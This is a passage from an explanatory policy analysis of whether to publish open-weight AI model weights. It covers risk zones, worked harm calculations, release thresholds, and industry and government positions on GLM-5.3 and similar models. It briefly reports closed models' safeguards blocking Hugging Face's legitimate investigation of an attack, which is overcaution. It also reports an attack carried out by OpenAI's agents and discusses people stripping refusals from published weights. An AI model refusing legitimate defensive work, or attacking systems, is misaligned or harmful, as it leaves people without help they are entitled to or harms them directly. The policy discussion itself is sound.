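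### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework with Z.ai staff, so it gives some idea of how the company thinks about such decisions. It sorts models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safeguards:

- In the *green zone*, the risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the refusals or train the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and watch for problems afterward.
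- In the *yellow zone*, the risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards by the developer and by hosting platforms. The developer can offer hosted access, admit vetted researchers and auditors, or release the model in stages.
- In the *red zone*, the model has crossed a red line for a particular danger, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. The developer suspends or postpones release and assesses the model again.

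The yellow zone is difficult for open-weight models because most of its safeguards stop working once the developer publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues compare their framework with a general one for frontier models, in which yellow-zone safeguards include checking users' identities, filtering API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. All of these require the developer to control access, so a model that is safe enough only with such controls is no longer safe enough once its weights are public.

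A yellow-zone model can therefore stay in restricted release, but it should move to full release only once it enters the green zone, not just because a set period has passed. That could happen if defenders repair the software it can attack, the developer removes some of its abilities, or a comparable model becomes public and reduces the risk that release would add. In the harm model, the green zone roughly corresponds to capability below the crossover, since the test includes copies without refusals.

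Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and write that Z.ai published the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations and preparations. Under the framework, the evaluation results must also show that the risk from a stripped copy is acceptable. Z.ai doesn't say in its published account whether they did.

A developer can also discover after publication that a model belongs in the red zone. Tse and colleagues say that hosts, distribution sites and others would then have to respond, because the developer can't reverse the release.

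### The case for waiting

A developer cannot undo the publication of weights, so waiting is most valuable when the evidence about a model's risks is poor. If tests a month from now might show that the model can do serious harm, a developer who waits for the results can still decide to withhold the weights.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. They can look for flaws, warn software makers and install patches before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The benefit depends on how people use the gap. If the developer shares the model with nobody, defenders get a warning but can't use the model itself, which would help them most.

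Attackers have already begun using freely available AI tools. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. Axios doesn't say how much the agents contributed, so the report is better evidence that attackers are interested in these tools than that the tools make them more capable.

### The case against waiting

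#### Another developer may publish anyway

A developer has less reason to hold back a model if attackers will soon have an equally good one. The security-policy publication Lawfare argues that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive cyber tools from malicious actors, because open-weight models are already very useful for many tasks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the traeai report, called GLM-5.3 another step toward the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities.

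Restrictions in one country may also lead users to switch to models from other countries. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article. But GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute, because its cyber skill was closer to that of closed models from February. Attackers limited to a weaker model can still do less than they could if the strongest weights were public.

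If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation fulfills itself, and the models appear sooner than if each had waited for evidence. Each release then makes the next one look less harmful by comparison. A comparable release that has already happened is therefore a better reason to publish than a prediction of one, and a developer that has waited can still respond within days if a rival publishes.

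A rival that matches a model overall may not match it on the dangerous skill. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on a general index of AI ability, but GLM-5.3 was far better at building exploits. Developers should therefore compare models' ability to cause the specific harm that justified the delay.

#### Defenders may lose a useful tool

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents after closed models' safeguards blocked its investigation, according to Axios. Investigating an attack can involve reading malicious code and reconstructing what the intruder did. A filter may classify requests for help with this work as preparations for another attack.

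In such an emergency, the victim can also run an open-weight model immediately on its own servers, without asking a provider for permission or sending it confidential records. In this case, one of the leading closed providers had built the agents responsible for the attack. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that open weights help defenders respond quickly and depend less on a few companies.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can fail defenders when they most need help, but weaker evidence that the most capable models should be published immediately. Hugging Face did the work with a model that was several months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, which suggests that older open-weight models may be enough for much defensive work. Providers of closed models could also approve security teams before an emergency, although that would not help organizations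 they had overlooked or turned away.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that policymakers got this backwards by keeping defenders from using the best closed model while attackers got a nearly frontier-level one they could use unobserved. Some defenders did have access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which weakens the first half of his complaint. But Saxe is right that a restriction can leave smaller defenders worse off than attackers who ignore the rules. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it similarly argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

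#### Researchers and poorer users lose access

Withholding the weights prevents people from studying and adapting a model they could never have trained themselves. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outside researchers check developers' claims, and that they help users without reliable internet access. Withholding also leaves more power with the few companies and countries that can build such models.

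Hosted access can preserve some of these benefits. A student can use a hosted model cheaply, and an approved researcher can study the weights on the developer's servers. But the developer can withdraw either kind of access, and people in countries it doesn't serve may get neither. These losses are smaller if the developer delays the weights by a few months instead of withholding them permanently, especially when slightly older models remain available.

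### How the benefit shrinks when a rival is close behind

In the worked example, the strong model still caused 9,600 units of harm after release, even with refusals. Suppose that harm is spread evenly over a year, at 800 units a month, and that keeping the weights private prevents all of it until a comparable model becomes public. Suppose too that open weights would provide 300 units of benefit a month that hosted access can't.

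Preparation during the wait can reduce harm even after the wait ends. Suppose each month that vetted defenders spend preparing with the model prevents 2.5% of the following year's harm, or 240 units. Each month of withholding then has a net benefit of 800 − 300 + 240 = 740 units. All these values are illustrative.

| Time until a comparable model is public | Harm prevented during the wait | Benefits lost | Later harm prevented by preparation | Net benefit |
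|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 400 | 150 | 120 | 370 |
| Four months | 3,200 | 1,200 | 960 | 2,960 |
| Seven months | 5,600 | 2,100 | 1,680 | 5,180 |
| Two years | 19,200 | 7,200 | 5,760 | 17,760 |

AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber. With that lag, withholding the weights provides 17% to 29% of the benefit it would provide if no comparable model appeared for two years. Withholding is still worthwhile in this version because every month of it helps.

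That can change if withholding causes a one-off loss, such as customers and researchers moving permanently to another developer's models. With a one-off loss of 4,000 units, withholding is worthwhile only if the wait lasts at least 5.4 months, so a seven-month lead would be long enough but a four-month lead would not. If defenders made no use of the time, the net benefit would fall to 500 units a month, and even a seven-month lead would be too short. For a developer with a modest lead, much of the value of withholding therefore comes from giving defenders access during the wait.

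The four-to-seven-month estimate applies to developers at the closed frontier. A company that already leads among open-weight models has to consider the next open-weight release, which may come sooner. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 68 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and the newer model reportedly scored higher at building exploits. If Z.ai had kept its weights private until then, the net benefit in the example would have been about 1,650 units, before subtracting any one-off cost. Z.ai could not have known the date in advance, and Moonshot might have been more cautious if GLM-5.3 had not already been public.

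The calculation also treats each month of preparation as equally useful, which is unlikely. The first weeks may go to confirming flaws and contacting the software's maintainers, with most patches arriving later. Biological defenses take longer to build than software patches, so a delay of a few months would do less to help prepare them. The case for withholding then depends more on how long other developers also keep comparable weights private.

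## Where do developers, researchers and governments place the crossover?

Developers, researchers and governments place the crossover at different points mainly because they compare a new model with different things: a fixed level of danger, the models attackers already have, or the best model anyone has built. Hardly anyone argues that removable refusals are enough for a dangerous model. The main EU, US and Chinese measures don't settle where the crossover is, because none of them sets a level of danger above which a developer must keep the weights private.

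### Four rules

Let *c* be what a model can do for an attacker after someone removes its refusals and strengthens its harmful skills. Each rule compares *c* with something else.

| Rule | Publish the weights if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | *c* is below a fixed danger level | OpenAI's main argument for gpt-oss |
| Marginal | *c* is little better than what attackers can already get | Thinking Machines' argument for Inkling |
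| Frontier-relative | *c* is no better than the best existing model, open or closed | Moonshot's aim for cyber |
| Lower-threshold | *c* is below a danger level set lower than the one for closed models | Tse and colleagues' framework |

Developers can combine these rules, as OpenAI did when it used both an absolute and a marginal argument for gpt-oss.

### A fixed level of danger

Under an absolute rule, a rival's release doesn't change whether a model meets the threshold. OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion about whether gpt-oss was "High" in biology even if DeepSeek had never published a model. Refusals don't affect the result either, because evaluators test a copy of the model that doesn't refuse.

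Choosing the level is difficult. Nobody has validated a threshold by showing that models above it give people substantial help with an attack and that models below it don't. For example, OpenAI's "High" level in biology concerns help for novices, but even the largest laboratory trial with novices could neither confirm nor rule out such help.

Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set out thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They cite a preliminary report in which the UN's scientific panel on AI says shared thresholds are urgently needed.

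Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a system that would need such thresholds. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he called for mandatory tests of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", covering cyber, biological and alignment risks (whether a model does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that tests should establish whether open-weight models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it.

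Amodei specified who must take the test but not which result should stop a release. He also did not say that testers should remove a model's refusals first, and a test that left them in would badly understate the risk of publishing the weights. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, including in China, and thought limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible because it is in China's interest too.

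The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, would use a similar test to encourage releases. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes legal protection that would let leading AI companies cooperate on security threats without breaking competition law. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed independent risk evaluations. The researchers want these models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, and they admit that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow. It would be narrowest in cyber, where Moonshot found that most of a model's skill came with its general coding ability.

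### What attackers can already get

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging open models by their marginal risk. Tse and colleagues cite it in support of the same comparison.

This is a sensible way for a developer to make a single decision. Weights that are already public will stay public, so the developer can affect only what its own release adds.

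The problem appears when many developers make the same comparison in turn. In the worked example, society tolerates 1,000 units of remaining harm, and casual misusers account for 100 of them. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the determined group's uplift by 0.02 percentage points over the model before it, adding 190 units of harm. Each release looks acceptable because it adds less than a fifth of the limit, but the total reaches 860 units after four releases and exceeds the limit after the fifth, at 1,050.

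Developers could avoid this by comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date, but that baseline would work much like a fixed danger level and ignore what attackers have obtained since. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether accumulated gains have changed the right threshold for release. That would help, but each developer would still have to decide how much of the accumulated gain it should take responsibility for.

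The result also depends on which alternatives the baseline includes. Almost no open-weight release adds risk beyond what the best closed models could do without their safeguards, but many add risk beyond what a criminal can get out of those models in practice. The second baseline is the relevant one, though it is harder to measure.

Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. They also warn that a comparison made at release can miss later harm, since people may train the model further. They want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in training data, post-training, design, tools or method of release. GLM-5.3 illustrates the need for retesting, since new post-training alone raised its score for building exploits to more than double GLM-5.2's.

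### The best model anyone has built

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express.

The most capable models are closed, so this rule lets a developer publish any model up to the level of systems that other companies restrict. Kimi K3.1 Pro passes easily, with 74.7% on ExploitBench against 100% for GPT-6 Astra. It also scored about 20 points higher than GLM-5.3, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 is the more relevant comparison for an attacker whom closed providers would turn away.

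The permitted level also rises as closed models improve. The leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in July 2026, so an open-weight model scoring 80% would have exceeded that average. By October, the same model would have been 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100%. A school or small business whose defenses hadn't changed since July would have been no better protected. Because no model can score above 100%, a developer that relied on this test alone could no longer break the rule.

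The best argument for Moonshot's rule is that defenders with access to the best closed models get each new level of skill first. This helps only if people have time to install patches before the open-weight model arrives. Moonshot's stated aim includes no minimum delay, so a developer could follow it and still match the best closed model a week after its release.

Other Chinese developers have become more cautious without publishing a rule. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Bloomberg, November 2026) that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a threshold where "it's actually possible to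 do harm".

Safety may not be the only motive. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Alibaba had kept a top model private earlier in 2026, apparently for business reasons. China's government also proposed export controls on some cyber-capable AI a few weeks before these releases.

### A lower line for open weights

Tse and colleagues hold that an open-weight model crosses a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. To apply the worked example to a closed model, suppose the provider's filters, identity checks and monitoring leave determined misusers a 10% chance of getting the full uplift, and casual misusers a 1% chance. The determined group's uplift could then reach about 0.99 percentage points before the remaining harm passed 1,000 units. With open weights and refusals alone, the limit was about 0.095 points, roughly a tenth as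 much.

How far this lower threshold should sit below the original depends on which version of the model evaluators test. If they test only the released model, part of the adjustment has to make up for abilities that its refusals conceal. If they test a copy without refusals, they have already measured those abilities, and lowering the threshold by the full amount would count them twice. Some adjustment would still make sense, because more people can use the weights, nobody can monitor that use, and the developer can't reverse a mistake.

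Tse and colleagues don't say how large the adjustment should be. This is reasonable, given how little anyone knows about the quantities involved, but it makes the rule hard to enforce. Two developers could apply very different margins and both claim to have followed it.

They also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit. One that matches them should go through standardized tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks. This saves small developers a lot of work, but it has the same weakness as Moonshot's rule. A model whose abilities haven't changed could drop to the lighter checks as closed models improve.

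### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On July 24 a large group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. The signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend.

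The signatories argue that open weights let more organizations build on advanced AI, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one provider. They accept that the risks are "real and distinct", that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They don't claim that refusals will survive modification, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also say that outsiders can't easily detect failures in closed models, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure.

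They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and set no capability level at which a developer should stop publishing weights. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a release. That suits harms that start small and leave time to respond, but it is much harder to defend for a pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be the catastrophe.

In a statement published by Anthropic on July 27, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition.

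He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was most worried about biology. He thought a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenses would take years to build even in the best case. He slightly overstated the letter's position on safeguards, since the signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

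Both sides have money at stake. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and many signatories want to reduce the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models.

Anthropic sells only closed models, and cheaper open-weight ones put pressure on its prices. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies from competitors. Mandatory testing would probably also cost Anthropic less than it would cost a smaller rival, since Anthropic already tests its models extensively.

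The companies' public positions are an imperfect guide to what they want. Axios described OpenAI as allied with Anthropic against open models two days before the date on the letter that OpenAI later signed. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. That could be consistent with Amodei's denial, because a restriction need not be a ban, but it makes his statement less reassuring to competitors. In his favor, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that he had also warned about his own company's models and that his warnings helped prompt a US ban on those models.

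### What governments require

| | Binding | Proposed or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | testing and reporting duties for models with systemic risk | a code of practice that explains how to meet those duties |
| United States | export controls, used in June 2026 against two closed models | voluntary testing that leaves out Chinese open-weight models; proposals for mandatory testing |
| China | registration before exporting listed AI technologies | licenses for the largest and highest-ranked models, with easier terms for open release |

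#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to Tse and colleagues, developers must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. The Act makes these duties binding, but signing the accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary.

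These duties give a regulator grounds to ask what a model can do without its refusals. They don't specify which results should lead a developer to withhold the weights, and none of them defines refusals as a sufficient safeguard.

Someone who modifies a model can also become its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its capabilities or systemic risk. In principle, someone who removes a dangerous model's refusals and posts the result might take on a developer's duties. Enforcing those duties against an anonymous uploader outside the EU would be very difficult.

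#### The United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary program for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. On August 4 the White House told leading US companies that the program would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government had not yet published the program's framework and was considering keeping it private.

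CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.3. Those tests help defenders understand the models, but Z.ai did not need CAISI's approval to publish GLM-5.3.

The US government has been much stricter with closed models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get export licenses before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that the order came in an unpublished letter, and that access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with additional safeguards. The government issued a binding order restricting models that already had filters and monitoring, but asked for no tests of models that anyone could download. One practical reason is that it can't recall published weights, and it has jurisdiction over Anthropic but not over Chinese developers.

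US politicians have proposed broader rules. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory safety tests of the most advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would vet models with advice from industry. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, opposed a regulatory regime, saying it would be "obsolete 48 hours after" going through the process. Another option, described in the New York Times report cited by The Decoder, is to ban specific Chinese models on national security grounds. Such a ban would do little about attackers who ignore it, as Amodei argued about a general ban.

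#### China

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains that companies would need a license to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- Training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations.
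- The model has at least 2 trillion weights.
- The model ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. Exporters of some AI tools for finding vulnerabilities would need a license. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the danger of misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

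However, the draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release. For licensed technologies, the ministries also plan easier terms for open-source releases, such as automatic approval. Akin adds that foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or API, while running it on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft thus similarly distinguishes holding the weights from using a service, but it makes publishing the weights to everyone easier.

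Size is also a poor measure of danger. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by October 20 and only four had more than 2 trillion weights. A developer could stay below that limit with a slightly smaller model. The top-ten condition could cover many more models, because the ministries would count rankings for overall performance, specialist skills, usage, safety and training efficiency, without naming an official one. ChinaTalk also warns that companies have an incentive to rush out large models before the rules take effect, which would work against careful staged release.

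The consultation closed on November 15, but the rules were still a draft when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on December 3. Only the registration requirement already applies. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, companies must register before they license listed model weights for use abroad, but this is separate from needing an export license.

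According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly. Neither registration nor the draft's three conditions for large models depends on whether a model's safeguards would survive release.

### Four verdicts on GLM-5.3

Whether GLM-5.3 has passed the crossover depends on which rule is used. The table covers only cyberattacks and describes the situation in late August 2026, when Z.ai published the model's weights. The ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from Z.ai.

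| Rule | Comparison | Publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, using OpenAI's "High" level | GLM-5.2 had already matched a "High" closed model on short tasks, and GLM-5.3 was better | probably not |
| Absolute, using OpenAI's "Critical" level | GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 simulated attacks | probably |
| Marginal | 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 32.2% for Kimi K3 | no |
| Frontier-relative | 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5 | yes |
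| Lower-threshold, starting from "High" | stricter than the absolute rule at the same level | no |
| Lower-threshold, starting from "Critical" | depends on a margin that nobody has set | unclear |

The two absolute verdicts are uncertain, because test scores alone don't prove that a model has or hasn't reached one of OpenAI's levels.

The same marginal test would have allowed Z.ai to release GLM-5.3, unchanged, 68 days later. By then Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, so GLM-5.3 would have added little to what attackers could already get.

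The results are different for biology. GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models on research tasks, so a frontier-relative rule would allow release. A marginal rule might also allow it, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already public and had scored about 60% on the pathogen test. However, GLM-5.3 has no comparable published score. An absolute rule with a precautionary threshold would probably not allow release, because a developer could not confidently rule out serious uplift. A developer that checks for several dangers should therefore withhold the weights if the model fails on any one of them, rather than averaging the results.

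Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and two months later its staff helped write a framework that sets a lower threshold for open-weight models. They did not say in the framework whether GLM-5.3 would have met that threshold.

Government rules would not have prevented the release of GLM-5.3. The US program doesn't cover the model. China had not yet proposed its controls, and GLM-5.3, with about 750 billion weights, is well below the draft's size limit. The draft might still cover it as a top-ten model for cyber skill, but an open release could then qualify for automatic approval. In the EU, Z.ai would have had to test and document the model if it counted as a systemic risk.

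### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Two people can reach opposite verdicts because they estimate the harm differently or because they accept different amounts of it. The worked example assumes that the determined group has ten members and that 1,000 units of harm are tolerable, which puts the crossover at about 0.095 percentage points of uplift for that group. Someone who thinks the group has only one member would put it at about 0.95 points, and someone who accepts the estimate of ten but would tolerate 10,000 units of harm would put it at about 1.04 points. These two people would support almost the same releases for different reasons.

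Much of the dispute between Amodei and the letter's signatories is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, which new evidence could help settle. The answer may well be different for software and for biological viruses. Useful evidence would include a novice trial with 2026 models, tests against actively defended networks, and records of how quickly organizations install patches.

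Some evidence of misuse has begun to appear. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries. This is stronger evidence than forum discussions about what a model might do, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model, which is the number needed to apply a marginal rule.

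More evidence would not settle how much harm to accept in return for cheaper AI, more competition and less dependence on a few companies, or who should bear the burden of proof. The signatories want to see demonstrated harm before governments restrict open weights, while Amodei wants developers to test for danger before release. People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about who bears that burden, especially when the possible harm is a pandemic.

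Most companies present their positions as fact, which makes these disagreements harder to see. A developer could make its position clearer by publishing, before it tests a model, the harm it wants to prevent, the result that would make it withhold the weights, and the evidence that would make it change that limit. OpenAI kept its internal biology thresholds for gpt-oss private, and Moonshot has stated an aim for cyber but no numerical limit. Without clear public limits, outsiders can't tell whether a developer released a model because it thinks the danger is low or because it is willing to accept more danger.
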